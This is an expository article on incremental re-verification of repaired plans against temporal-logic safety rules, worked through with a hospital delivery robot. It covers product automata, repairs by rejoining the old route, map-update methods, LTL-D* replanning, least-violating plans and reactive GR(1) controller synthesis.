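# Incremental re-verification of repaired plans against temporal-logic safety constraints

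## Approved plans, small repairs and temporal-logic checks

Incremental re-verification checks a changed plan, program or controller by reusing the results of an earlier check and examining only what the change can affect. Full re-verification checks the whole thing again. The choice between them arises when one party proposes a plan, another approves it, and a human or machine executor has to change it partway through. For example, the executor may find a locked door or a service that no longer responds, and make a small repair. The approval covered the old plan, so someone has to work out how much of that approval still applies to the repaired plan.

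The problem is old in robotics and software engineering, and AI agents have made it common. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, considers an agent that discovers mid-execution that its plan is broken and can repair it, replan from scratch or give up the goal. Tewari's model penalizes each action in which the new plan departs from the old one, because other people have planned around the old one and human overseers may have approved it. If replanning itself carries no penalty, the penalty for these departures is the only reason to keep a broken plan.

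A specification is a formal statement of what a system must and must not do. Model checking automatically and exhaustively tests whether a model of the system satisfies the specification. If the test fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the specification.

### Meeting the rules and getting permission

Re-verification checks whether the changed plan still meets the specification, a question with a mathematical answer. Re-approval is a new decision by the responsible person or body on whether the changed plan may go ahead. The two are easy to confuse because working systems sometimes use one name for both.

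*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) presents a mission planner for farm robots. A user describes a mission in ordinary language. One language model turns the description into a mission plan, and a second separately turns the same description into a temporal-logic formula. In the next stage, named "approval", software generates a few example runs that satisfy the formula, and an arbiter judges whether they match what the user had in mind. The arbiter can be a person, but in the experiments it was a language model from a different provider. If the arbiter accepts the runs, the model checker SPIN tests the mission plan against the formula, and a plan that passes goes to the robot.

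SPIN's check is a calculation, so a machine can redo it after a repair as long as the formula still applies. The arbiter's judgement about what somebody wants is harder to carry over, because the arbiter saw sample runs of the formula but never the plan itself. For example, a detour might take a noisy machine past sleeping patients at night. If nobody wrote a rule about noise, the detour would pass re-verification, even though the person who approved the original route might have refused it.

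The formula may also have been wrong from the start. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations from natural language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. This result comes from a single benchmark, predates newer models, and concerns a planning language rather than temporal logic. Still, if a rule is mistranslated, even a faultless check against it is of no use to someone approving the original plan or a repaired one.

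### A rule for a hospital robot

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for verifying programs in 1977, is a language for rules about sequences of events. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, plain statements that are true or false in each state of a run. The usual connectives join them: "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Four operators deal with time:

- X p ("next"): p holds in the next state.
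- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or in some later state.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and in every later state.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before that point.

Take a hospital robot that delivers medicine. Once it has passed through the waste room, it must not enter a ward until it has washed. Let *waste*, *ward* and *wash* be true when the robot is in the waste room, in a ward or at the washing station. The rule is then

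G(waste → (¬ward W wash)).

This formula means that whenever the robot is in the waste room, it must stay out of the ward from then on until it washes. The operator W is "weak until": p W q holds if p U q holds, or if q never happens and p stays true forever. The rule uses W because under the ordinary U, a robot that emptied its bin, parked for the night and never washed would break the rule even if it stayed out of the ward.

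Requirements of this kind have a standard form. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, Specification Patterns' catalogue of formulas for common requirements, gives the absence of P after Q until R as G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)). The added ¬R does not change the meaning, because ¬ward W wash already holds whenever *waste* and *wash* are both true.

The hospital rule is a safety property, meaning roughly that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define this precisely: if an infinite run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of that run cannot be extended into one that complies. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call such a beginning a bad prefix. For the robot, any finite run that visits the waste room and then a ward with no wash in between is a bad prefix. A liveness property, such as "the medicine eventually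 arrives", requires something good to happen eventually, and every finite run can still be extended into one that complies. The ordinary until, p U q, combines the two, since p must not fail before q holds (safety) and q must eventually hold (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be expressed as a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold.

An executor making repairs can detect a safety violation from a finite record, but no finite record can show that a liveness property has failed. A long series of individually harmless repairs could therefore postpone the delivery forever without any one of them being the violation. Plans with a fixed last step avoid this problem. Dantas and colleagues evaluate such plans using a version of LTL for finite runs, in which "eventually" means before the plan ends.

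### The automaton and the two routes

Applying the rule mechanically requires a model of the hospital and a device that tracks the rule. The model is a transition system, which consists of states (here, the rooms), the allowed moves between them, and labels giving the propositions true in each state. The approved route runs from the pharmacy through corridor A and then B to the ward.

The tracking device is a finite automaton with three states, *clean*, *contaminated* and *violated*. It starts in *clean* and takes one step each time the robot enters a room, according to that room's label. In *clean*, the waste room moves the automaton to *contaminated*, and any other room leaves the state unchanged. In *contaminated*, the washing station returns it to *clean*, a ward moves it to *violated*, and any other room leaves the state unchanged. The automaton never leaves *violated*, because no continuation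 of a bad prefix can satisfy the constraint.

Now a stalled trolley blocks the passage from corridor A to corridor B. The robot detours through the waste room, which has doors to both corridors, and keeps the rest of its route.

| Step | Approved route | Automaton | Repaired route | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pharmacy | clean | pharmacy | clean |
| 1 | corridor A | clean | corridor A | clean |
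| 2 | corridor B | clean | waste room | contaminated |
| 3 | ward | clean | corridor B | contaminated |
| 4 | | | ward | violated |

The repaired plan breaks the rule at its last move, from corridor B into the ward. The repair did not change that move, which was acceptable in the approved plan. The two new moves, into the waste room and out to a corridor, are both allowed, so someone who examined only the new steps would approve the repair.

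The two columns differ at corridor B in their history, and the automaton's state summarizes the part of that history that matters. A product state pairs the system's state with the automaton's state, so it distinguishes the two visits to the corridor. The approved route passes through (corridor B, clean) and the repaired one through (corridor B, contaminated). Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas, in *Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces*, plan robot routes in a graph of these pairs. One pair leads to another when the robot can make the physical move and the automaton has a matching transition for the label of the region the robot enters.

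### The rejoining condition

When does the old verdict on the rest of the route survive a repair? Write the approved route as states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, let L(s) be the labels of state s, and let qₖ be the automaton's state after the robot enters sₖ. The automaton above is deterministic, which is to say that its current state and the next label fix its next state. So there is a function δ with

qₖ₊₁ = δ(qₖ, L(sₖ₊₁)).

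Suppose the repaired route leaves the approved route and rejoins it at sⱼ with the automaton in qⱼ, the same state as on the approved route. The next move leads to sⱼ₊₁ with the same labels as before, so both inputs to δ are the same and the automaton goes to qⱼ₊₁. By the same argument at each later step, the two runs agree all the way to sₙ. None of the states from qⱼ to qₙ was *violated* on the approved route, so none is *violated* on the repaired route from sⱼ onward.

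A repair therefore passes the check if the detour never reaches *violated*, the detour rejoins the old route in the same product state, and the remaining moves are still possible with their labels unchanged. The remaining moves do not have to be checked against the rule again, however many there are. In the hospital, a detour from the waste room to the washing station and then to corridor B meets the second condition because it arrives in (corridor B, clean).

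The third requirement is easy to forget. If staff respond to the blockage by wheeling patients into corridor B for the afternoon, that corridor gains the label *ward*, and the old verdict on the corridor no longer holds, even for a robot that never left its route.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the robot had been heading for the laundry, it could have rejoined in *contaminated* and finished without violating any constraint, but showing that would have required a run over the remaining steps. A mismatch can also be favourable. If the approved route passed through a corridor in *contaminated* and the repaired one arrives there in *clean*, the old remainder is still safe, because every continuation that is acceptable from *contaminated* is acceptable from *clean*. In general, the old remainder is safe if the new product state permits every continuation that the old one permitted,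 which is simplest to confirm when the two states are the same.

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible states after the same history. One can still use it by tracking the set of possible states, in which case "the same product state" means the same set. Guo and colleagues instead use an automaton that accepts good runs, and their planner stores one accepting path through the product graph. A detour that returns to a product state on that path can reuse the rest of the path.

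### What belongs in the state

The argument above holds only if the state includes every quantity the rules depend on. Otherwise, two situations can look identical even though only one satisfies the rules. Suppose the hospital adds that the robot must never enter a ward with its battery below 20 percent, or that medicine must arrive within thirty minutes of leaving the pharmacy. Then "corridor B, clean" no longer fully describes the state. The robot that detoured to the washing station is in corridor B and clean, but it has used more charge and time than the approved plan allowed for. Its true state is different, so the old verdict does not automatically carry over.

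Putting battery level and elapsed time into the state corrects the reasoning but greatly increases the number of states. Twenty rooms and three automaton states make 60 product states. Recording the battery in whole percentages, from 0 to 100, raises this to 6,060, and adding a clock with sixty one-minute readings raises it to 363,600. Exact rejoining also becomes rare, since almost any detour takes a little extra time. Coarse bands reduce the number of states (five battery bands instead of 101 levels), provided that the band edges line up with the thresholds in the rules and the model accounts for how charge drains within a band. When more of a quantity is always better, as with charge, the repaired plan only needs to rejoin with at least as much as before, by the same reasoning as with *clean* and *contaminated*. If it rejoins with less, the rest of the plan needs checking.

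### What a full check costs, and three ways to save

A single fixed route needs very little of this effort. Running the automaton over the repaired route takes four steps, and a route of a thousand moves would take a thousand, which a computer completes almost instantly. Incremental methods become worthwhile when the plan being approved is more than one sequence, such as a controller that must react to whatever people do, several robots sharing corridors, or a network with many possible paths. In these cases, the checker must cover every run of the model.

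For a safety rule, Kupferman and Vardi reduce this to a reachability question, which is whether any run of the product can reach a state that marks a bad prefix. The size of the product is the number of model states times the number of automaton states, and both can be very large. Model states multiply with every component, so ten devices with ten states each give ten billion combinations. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Guo and colleagues give the worst-case time for searching their product graph afresh as on the order of 2^|φ| · |Π|, where |φ| is the length of the formula and |Π| the number of regions. Model checking for LTL is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

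A deterministic automaton that recognises every bad prefix can be even larger, doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi show that it is seldom needed, because for the safety formulas people naturally write, the ordinary automaton, with a small modification and no further growth, detects at least one bad prefix of every violating run. The hospital rule needs three states, and most rules a ward manager could state in a sentence probably need about as many, so the formula is usually less of a problem than the model.

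Re-verification can take less computation if it reuses old results. The rejoining condition does this by comparing the repaired plan's product states with those reached at each step of the approved plan. This requires the original checker to have stored those states as well as its verdict.

Another approach is to restrict the search to a neighbourhood of the damage. Tewari calculates the size of that neighbourhood when the plan is a graph of actions in which some rely on the effects of others. If one randomly chosen action breaks, the expected number of actions to revalidate is 1 + R/n, where n is the number of actions and R is the number of ordered pairs joined by a chain of dependencies. For twelve actions, this is 1 if they are all independent, 2 if they form four parallel chains of three, and 6.5 if they form a single chain.

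Tewari notes that a broken action does less damage when it has a substitute with the same effects, because later actions keep their support. The hospital detour gets the robot into corridor B, as the blocked move would have, and the physical preconditions for moving into the ward still hold. But the detour is equivalent to the blocked move only if it also leaves the automaton in the same state. A neighbourhood drawn from physical dependencies alone can omit the step where the rule fails.

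The last way is to check actions as they occur. A monitor tracks the automaton's current state and looks up each proposed move before the robot makes it; a shield also blocks or replaces unsafe moves. This takes one lookup per move and needs no model of the whole building, but it detects problems late. The robot can enter and leave the waste room, and the monitor flags an unsafe move only at the door of the ward, when the robot is already carrying the medicine and is some distance past the washing station. Dantas and colleagues found this kind of monitoring to be the most mature method for language-model agents, though its guarantees cover single steps or short horizons rather than whole plans.

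### Finding a repair is a different problem from checking one

The discussion so far has taken the repair as given, but someone has to find it. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) showed that adjusting a nearly right plan is, in the worst case, no easier than making a new one. In the paper, a state is a set of true facts, each operator has preconditions and effects, and a plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to the goal. Deciding whether any plan exists in this setting is PSPACE-complete.

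Modifying a plan cannot be easier in general than planning from scratch, which is the special case in which the old plan is empty. Nebel and Koehler show that repairing a good plan after a tiny change can also be hard. A planner could start with an empty goal, which the empty plan achieves, and add the goal's conditions one at a time, modifying the plan after each. This takes at most one modification per condition, so if every such modification were easy, all planning would be easy. Since planning is hard in general, these one-condition modifications cannot all be easy.

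More surprisingly, they show that conservative modification, where the new plan must keep as many of the old steps as possible, is NP-complete for a class of planning problems solvable in polynomial time. This holds even when the goal changes by a single condition or the initial state by a single fact. Their proof encodes a logical formula in the modification problem. For every variable, the old plan contains one step that erases the option "true" and one that erases the option "false". The new goal requires at least one option per variable to survive, so one step of each pair must be removed, and the limit on deletions allows no more. Choosing which steps to remove therefore amounts to finding truth values that satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem. A planner that did not have to keep old steps would leave out all of these.

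These are worst cases for planning problems whose states are defined implicitly by a list of facts, where n facts give up to 2ⁿ states. A robot with an explicit map of twenty rooms can find a detour by ordinary graph search. Later work has tried to identify which restrictions make plan reuse tractable. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013) keep the old plan whole and allow extra steps only before and after it, provided the steps before it lead exactly to the state from which the old plan started. This is the rejoining condition without the automaton. They find that keeping the number of added steps small does not by itself make the problem tractable, but drawing those steps from a small set of permitted actions does. None of the restrictions they study helps if one reuses only the sequence of actions and ignores the states it passed through.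 Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* similarly finds that adapting a specific plan is as hard as planning from scratch, but that storing additional information with the plan can make the problem easier in some cases.

Hanks and Weld's *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* gives a more encouraging estimate. If a planner faces b choices at each of n steps, planning from scratch takes time of roughly bⁿ. Adapting an old plan with k modifications takes roughly (b+1)ᵏ, because the planner has the extra choice of undoing something at each step. With b = 3, adaptation is faster as long as k is below about 80 percent of n. Hanks and Weld conservatively take this to mean that at most 40 percent of the old plan's actions can be wrong. Nebel and Koehler's own experiments on two plan-reuse systems gave mixed results. With SPA, which Hanks and Weld had built, reuse never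 took longer than planning from scratch when two block-stacking problems differed only in the number of blocks, but with less similar problems the modification alone sometimes took more than five times as long. With the other system, MRL, reuse always took longer on block-stacking problems that differed only in the number of blocks, but it saved time on tasks such as reading and deleting e-mail.

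Checking a candidate repair takes the same work whether it came from a complete planner, a language model or a porter's suggestion, so none of this makes re-verification hard. The results do affect what an approver can reasonably demand, because "change as little as possible" is a natural condition to attach to an approval but can turn an easy planning problem into a hard one. Nebel and Koehler accept that added difficulty only for replanning during execution, where disturbing the old plan causes problems of its own.

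## A robot's route repaired when its map is wrong

A patrol robot's map may be out of date, showing an opening where there is now a wall or an empty room that is now full of boxes. In 2013, Guo and colleagues published a method for this case. It keeps the task fixed, corrects the map as the robot learns about the building, checks whether the current plan still works, and repairs the plan if it doesn't.

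In their main example, the robot must visit regions A, B and C over and over and stay out of any region with an obstacle:

G F a₁ ∧ G F a₂ ∧ G F a₃ ∧ G ¬a₄.

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are true when the robot is in A, B and C respectively, and a₄ is true when it is in a region that an obstacle occupies. The formula G F p ("always eventually p") means that p is true infinitely often.

Because a₄ covers any obstacle, discovering a new one changes a label on the map but not the formula. If the rule listed the blocked regions by number, someone would have to rewrite it every time the robot found another one. Whoever approved the formula approved it for every layout of the building, though they may have considered only one.

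### A path followed by a loop

A patrol has no last step, so its plan cannot be a finite list of regions. The automaton for such a task is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. The product graph, whose states are pairs of a region and an automaton state, is finite. Any task the robot can satisfy therefore has a plan that consists of a path to an accepting product state and a loop from that state back to itself, which the robot repeats forever.

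This shape reduces an endless behaviour to a finite set of edges, which a computer can check. The computer can also check liveness in advance, because if the loop contains B, the robot will keep returning there for as long as it can follow the loop.

### Testing the old plan by set intersection

The robot collects two kinds of facts when it arrives in a region. It may learn that a move is possible or impossible, or that a region's labels differ from those on the map. The method edits the product graph directly:

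- For a new move from region i to region j, it adds an edge from (i, q) to (j, q′) wherever j's labels take the automaton from q to q′.
- For an impossible move, it deletes every edge from i to j, whatever the automaton states.
- For a changed label on j, it goes through the edges into j, deletes those that the new label rules out and adds those that it allows.

In the last case, only edges into j change, because the automaton reads a region's labels when the robot enters it. Rebuilding the graph for every new fact would give the same result but take much more computation.

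Let R be the set of deleted edges and E the set of edges in the old plan. By their Theorem 1, the old plan is still an accepting path of the corrected graph if and only if

R ∩ E = ∅.

A plan remains valid after a map update exactly when the update deletes none of the plan's edges. The update never changes which states are initial or accepting, so if all the plan's edges survive, the plan is still a path to an accepting state followed by a loop back to it. If an edge is missing, the plan is no longer a path in the graph. Added edges cannot invalidate the plan. A program can therefore check the plan without a search by storing its edges in a lookup table and looking up each deleted edge, so the work grows with the number of deletions, not the size of the graph.

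The theorem concerns the stored path through the product graph, which can fail even when the physical route complies with the safety rules. Suppose the hospital robot plans to go from the waste room through a corridor to the laundry, and the corridor turns out to contain a washing station. The robot will now leave the corridor clean, so the update deletes the edge on which it entered the corridor contaminated. The test then rejects the plan, although the same route breaks no rule. Checking only the old route against the automaton, with the new labels, would catch this false alarm and take much less computation than searching the whole graph.

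### Building a bridge

If the plan does use a deleted edge, the repair goes as follows.

1. Pick a deleted edge from x to y that the plan uses.
2. Search from x for any product state that comes later in the same part of the plan, whether that part is the path or the loop.
3. If the search finds one, keep the plan up to x, insert the connection (the "bridge"), and continue with the old plan from where the bridge lands.
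4. If there is no bridge, search from x for another accepting state with a loop of its own, and replace the rest of the plan.
5. Repeat until the plan uses no deleted edges.

A bridge meets the rejoining condition because it ends at a product state that was already in the plan, so the rest of the plan only has to pass the intersection test. The search runs on the corrected graph, so a bridge cannot introduce a deleted edge.

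Guo and colleagues claim in Theorem 3 that this procedure always finds an accepting path if the corrected graph contains one. They argue by counting the deleted edges that remain in the plan. Each repair lowers this finite count by at least one, so the procedure must end with a valid plan.

The argument covers only repairs that succeed. Steps 3 and 4 can both fail even when the robot has another way to do its task. Suppose a robot is at the top of a one-way ramp. Its plan leads down the ramp, through a door at the bottom and on to the patrol loop. A staircase from the top leads to the same loop. Before setting off, the robot learns that the door is locked. The broken edge starts at the bottom of the ramp, so both searches start there too, and both fail because the robot could not climb back up from there to reach the staircase. The automaton can create the same problem on a map with no ramps,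 since a contaminated robot stays contaminated if it cannot reach a washing station.

Any plan that the procedure returns is valid on the corrected map, which anyone can confirm by checking the plan's edges. But a failure does not prove that the task is impossible, so it is not a good reason to start relaxing the rules. A final search from the robot's present position would settle whether the task is possible, provided that it starts from every automaton state consistent with the robot's history. Resetting the automaton instead would discard the record of where the robot had been.

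### What the simulations measured

Guo and colleagues ran two simulations of the patrol task. In the first, a 6×6 grid and a four-state automaton gave 144 product states. The robot's map began with no walls or obstacles, and the simulation supplied the missing facts in two batches. The first batch contained two walls and six blocked regions. It removed 324 edges, and the repair called the path search 10 times. The second batch was the same size and took 13 calls, after which the plan was valid for the real layout.

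The second simulation had 12 regions and 48 product states. A wall and a blocked region removed 71 edges, and the repair took two calls. The robot later discovered two more walls, each of which removed 32 edges. The plan used none of those edges, so it stayed valid without any search.

These counts are higher than the number of edges the graph actually lost. One wall blocks a move in two directions, and the update deletes each direction for all 4 × 4 pairs of automaton states, which makes 32 deletions. Some of those pairs never had an edge between them.

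All computations finished within one second in MATLAB on a desktop computer. Guo and colleagues give no timings for a fresh search after the same updates, so the simulations show that the method works on small maps but not how much time it saves.

### A building that stays still

Guo and colleagues' method assumes a static building with no moving obstacles, so each move and each label can change at most once, from what the map showed to what is really there. It also assumes that the robot discovers a wall before first trying to cross it and learns a region's true labels before first entering it. Otherwise the robot could find out that it had already crossed a forbidden region, which no repair to the remaining plan could undo.

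Liveness also depends on the building being static. If doors kept opening and closing, repeated repairs could postpone the visit to B forever, as with the hospital delivery. On a finite map where each fact changes at most once, there are only finitely many corrections, so the robot can eventually follow its last plan without further repairs.

Purohit and Saha (2021), in *DT*, allow obstacles to come and go, as long as the robot knows how long each one will last. For example, a warehouse worker might announce that a rack will be out of service for a certain time. The robot can then repair its route, switch to another loop or wait. In one of their examples, a robot that always switched to the shortest available loop completed two pickup and drop-off rounds by time step 50. A robot that always finished its next round as early as possible completed three, and one that planned further ahead completed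 four.

Physical robots also have to determine the state of their surroundings. *LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repairs plans for two-armed robots that move and assemble objects. Its rules specify the preconditions and effects of actions and do not use temporal logic. If something knocks away a block that later steps rely on, the system keeps the unfinished steps and works backward through them from the goal to find what must be true before they resume. It then plans a short fragment to establish those conditions, and a separate validator checks the fragment and the retained steps together as one plan.

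In simulations with deliberate disturbances, the full system completed 60 percent of tasks and restored 72 percent of the disturbed conditions. Without the validator, these figures fell to 57 and 62 percent. Replanning all the remaining steps, instead of repairing locally, lowered task completion to 54 percent and made the robot redo more work that was still good. The system can return "unresolved" and stop when repeated camera views leave a fact uncertain. Removing this handling of uncertainty lowered restoration to 59 percent, more than removing the validator did. On real robots, with no deliberate disturbances, the system raised successes from 12 to 17 out of 30 trials. Most of the remaining failures on the hardest task, plugging in a network cable, came when the plug was aligned but did not seat, which no check of the plan could have prevented.

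### Valid moves that lead to a dead end

In Guo and colleagues' simulations, the robot treats unexplored regions as clear until it learns otherwise. A repair can therefore be valid on the known map and still lead the robot somewhere from which it can't finish its task. Taheri and Aksaray (2026), in *Temporal-Logic-Aware Frontier-Based Exploration*, study a rescue robot that must find a person and bring them to a safe exit, on terrain with slopes that it can descend but not climb. The robot breaks no rule by going down to the first person it sees, but if there is no exit below, it can never complete the rescue.

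Their planner looks for what they call commit states, which are automaton states from which some sequence of events that would have completed the task from the beginning no longer completes it. This test compares permitted continuations, as the rejoining condition does, and depends only on the formula, so the planner can run it before the robot has seen any of the map. The robot then avoids commit states while it has anywhere else to explore, unless it already knows a complete route to the end of the task.

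Taheri and Aksaray tested this on 500 random maps, each with five one-way areas. Their robot completed the task on all of them, compared with 35 percent for an earlier method that accepts any progress that doesn't break a rule. The maps suited a cautious robot, because each had a person and an exit that it could reach without entering a one-way area. If the only survivor is at the bottom of a one-way slope, someone has to decide whether the robot should take the risk.

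### Keeping the repaired plan cheap

A bridge returns the robot to its old loop, even if the loop now contains a long detour that the robot must repeat on every circuit. LTL-D* (Ren, Miller and colleagues, 2024) instead finds the optimal valid plan after each change. It builds on D* Lite, a route-finding method that reuses its earlier calculations.

For each state s, D* Lite stores a value g(s), the cost of getting from s to the goal. It compares this with a value calculated from the states one step ahead:

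rhs(s) = min over next states s′ of [cost(s, s′) + g(s′)].

If the two values agree, D* Lite does not need to update the state. A locked door changes the second value for the state in front of it. D* Lite corrects that state's stored cost, then checks the states that lead to it, and continues until no further correction could affect the robot's best route.

Suppose room Q is one step from the goal, and room S is two steps from it by a separate route. Room P is next to both, and Q and S are next to each other, so the stored costs are 1 for Q, 2 for S and 2 for P. If the door from Q to the goal jams, the best routes from Q and P both go through S, and both their costs rise to 3. The costs of S and the room between it and the goal don't change. The stored costs also remain usable as the robot moves, because D* Lite measures them from each room to the goal, not from the robot.

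A patrol has no single goal, so Ren and colleagues create one. For each accepting state, they first find the cheapest loop back to it. They then add an artificial goal and connect every accepting state to it, with a cost that reflects the state's best loop. The cheapest route from the robot to the artificial goal selects both the path and the loop. The total to minimize is

cost(path) + β · cost(loop),

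where β sets how heavily the loop counts. When the map changes, D* Lite updates the loop searches and then the main search. The result may be a longer journey now to reach a loop that is cheaper from then on.

Ren and colleagues tested LTL-D* on grids from 10×10 to 100×100, with a robot that could see only the neighbouring cells and had to visit four locations in order, repeating the cycle forever. The largest product graph had 320,000 states and about 2.4 million transitions. LTL-D* replanned roughly 100 times faster than searching from scratch after each change. It was about ten times slower than Guo and colleagues' local repair, but it found lower-cost routes, and the difference grew with the size of the map.

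LTL-D* minimizes travel cost, so it can discard most of an approved route to reduce that cost slightly, whereas a bridge would keep as much of the route as it could. One remedy would be to add a penalty for every move outside the approved route, much as Tewari penalizes departures from the old plan. The search would then balance travel cost against the penalty, without any other change to the algorithm.

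Reuse also depends on the formula staying the same. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses LTL-D* for teams of ground robots and drones. When a robot meets a new obstacle, the system deletes edges from its product graph and repairs the stored costs. New tasks change the robot's formula and automaton, so the system has to build a new product graph. With 1,000 map points and a five-state automaton, this graph has about 20,500 states and 295,000 transitions, and building it takes longer than searching it.

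An operator of this system can change either the map or the task with one sentence, which a language model classifies as, for example, a new obstacle or a new task. Reporting a wall corrects the map, but asking the robot to carry something to point C gives it a new task. Approval of the old task does not cover the new one, even if the new plan satisfies the new formula.

### When no valid plan is left

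Sometimes the robot cannot satisfy the formula at all. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, obstacles block the only passage to location C. LTL-D* then returns a least-violating plan, in which the robot skips C and goes from B to D.

To find such a plan, the algorithm lets the automaton take steps that a region's real labels do not permit. The penalty for each such step is the number of atomic propositions that would have to change for the step to be allowed. The algorithm minimizes the total penalty first and uses travel cost only to break ties. A fully valid plan has zero penalty, so the algorithm returns one whenever one exists. Ren and colleagues again report a speed-up of more than two orders of magnitude over searching from scratch.

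A plan that passes an ordinary check satisfies a formula that someone has already approved, but a least-violating plan breaks that formula in a way nobody has accepted. The size of the penalty is a poor guide to how bad the breach is. For example, the hospital robot might now be able to reach the ward only through the waste room, with the washing station locked.

If the task is only to reach a ward eventually, the planner can break the formula in two ways with a penalty of 1. It can treat the waste room as an ordinary room and go on to the ward, or treat the corridor as a ward and stop there. The robot stops in the corridor because it is closer. If the task is instead to reach a ward where a nurse is present to sign for the medicine, treating the corridor as such a place gets two propositions wrong, and that plan's penalty rises to 2. The least-violating plan is then to carry contamination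 into the ward, an effect on patients that nobody chose by requiring a signature.

The penalty comes from an earlier paper by Guo and Dimarogonas, *Reconfiguration in Motion Planning of Single- and Multi-agent Systems*, which weighs it against the cost of the plan. One improvement is to mark some rules as unbreakable. *Distributed Plan Reconfiguration via Knowledge Transfer in Multi-agent Systems*, also by Guo and Dimarogonas, divides a task into hard and soft parts. *Iterative Temporal Planning in Uncertain Environments with Partial Satisfaction Guarantees*, by Lahijanian, Maly and colleagues (2016), makes all the safety rules hard and the goals soft. Either approach could keep the contaminated robot out of the ward.

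A person still has to choose how the soft goals may be partly satisfied. In an example from Lahijanian and colleagues, an office robot has to fetch a duster from a supply cabinet before it visits a desk to dust it, but the door to the cabinet's room is closed. The robot could complete one more of the listed visits by going to the desk anyway, but it would have nothing to dust with. The formula specifies only places and their order, not why the order matters. Lahijanian and colleagues offer three methods of partial satisfaction for different intentions, and the person choosing has to know which intention applies.

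In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025) have the user make these choices in advance by listing acceptable compromises and giving each one a penalty. In their shopping example, the penalty is 5 for buying bread at a bakery instead of the supermarket, 7 for buying ice cream at another shop, and 12 for leaving out the ice cream. An approver could sign the list together with the original plan, and a repair that used only the listed compromises would then stay within the approval.

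The approver would have to look at the weights as well as the list, because the planner multiplies the penalties by a weight and adds the result to the length of the route. If the weight is low, the planner could send the robot to the bakery to save a long trip, even though the supermarket has bread. If none of the listed compromises makes the task possible, the planner reports that it is infeasible, which leaves the decision with the approver.

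## Local patches to a controller that reacts to its surroundings

Guo and colleagues repair a single path through a building in which only the robot moves. If a cleaner is pushing a cart around the same corridors, no fixed path is reliably safe, because the robot may have to wait, turn back or go around the cart, depending on where it is. The robot's plan has to be a strategy, which gives its next move in every situation it could meet.

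Reactive synthesis constructs a strategy by treating the task as a game between the robot and its environment, which includes everything that changes outside the robot's control. In each round the environment moves, then the robot observes the move and responds. A strategy is winning if every run that follows it satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. The strategy therefore also works when the environment isn't trying to obstruct the robot, as when a distracted cleaner gets in its way.

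A computer can store such a strategy as a finite graph. Each node records the positions of the robot and the cleaner, and anything the robot needs to remember. Each node also has an outgoing edge for every move the cleaner could make next. A repair has to be correct along all of these edges. If the cleaner can step left, step right or stand still, ten rounds allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of moves, and a detour that works for one sequence could cause a collision in another.

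### Assumptions and guarantees

For an arbitrary LTL formula, finding a winning strategy can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, describe a much cheaper method for a fragment of LTL known as GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has the form

(G ρₑ ∧ G F e₁ ∧ … ∧ G F eₘ) → (G ρₛ ∧ G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ).

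The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the guarantees the robot must provide. The rule ρₑ limits the moves the environment can make from each state, and ρₛ does the same for the robot. The environment must make each of the conditions e₁ to eₘ true infinitely often, and the robot must reach each of the goals g₁ to gₙ infinitely often. A full specification also fixes where a run can start.

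In the hospital, ρₑ could state that the cleaner moves at most one cell at a time and stays within a few cells of the supply cupboard, and e₁ could state that the cleaner is at the cupboard. ρₛ would keep the robot from passing through walls or entering the cleaner's cell, and the goals would be the pharmacy and the ward. Without e₁, the cleaner could stand in a doorway forever, and no strategy could guarantee a delivery. The washing rule also fits this form if the state includes a true-or-false variable for contamination. Then ρₛ specifies how the variable changes and forbids the robot to enter a ward while the variable is true.

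The guarantees hold only if the assumptions do, so if the cleaner wanders into another wing, the robot no longer has to keep any of its guarantees. But in Bloem and colleagues' version of the game, the robot cannot break its rules first, because it must obey ρₛ for as long as the environment has obeyed ρₑ.

The recurring conditions leave a loophole, since a robot can also satisfy the formula by making one of the assumptions false. *Incremental Control Synthesis for Robotics in the Presence of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Livingston, 2016) gives the example of a robot that blocks a doorway when the specification assumes that the door will always eventually close. As long as the robot stays there, the door cannot close, and the robot never has to reach its goals.

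Bloem and colleagues' method needs on the order of m · n · N² operations on sets of states, where N is the number of states. This is much less computation than full LTL requires, but each true-or-false variable doubles N, so twenty variables give about a million states. A patch that involves only a tenth of the states would reduce the bound by a factor of a hundred.

### Replacing the controller near the obstacle

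Livingston, Murray and Burdick (2012), in *Backtracking temporal logic synthesis for uncertain environments*, make use of the fact that part of the game takes place in physical space, where some states are near each other and others are far apart. They assume that the map may be wrong but does not change, while other things can move around in it. When the robot finds a blocked cell, their method patches the controller around that cell:

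1. Draw a small neighbourhood around the blocked cell.
2. List the entry points, where the old controller brings the robot into the neighbourhood, and the exit points, where it takes the robot out.
3. For each entry point, synthesize a local controller that takes the robot to an exit point on the updated map, whatever the environment does within the assumptions.
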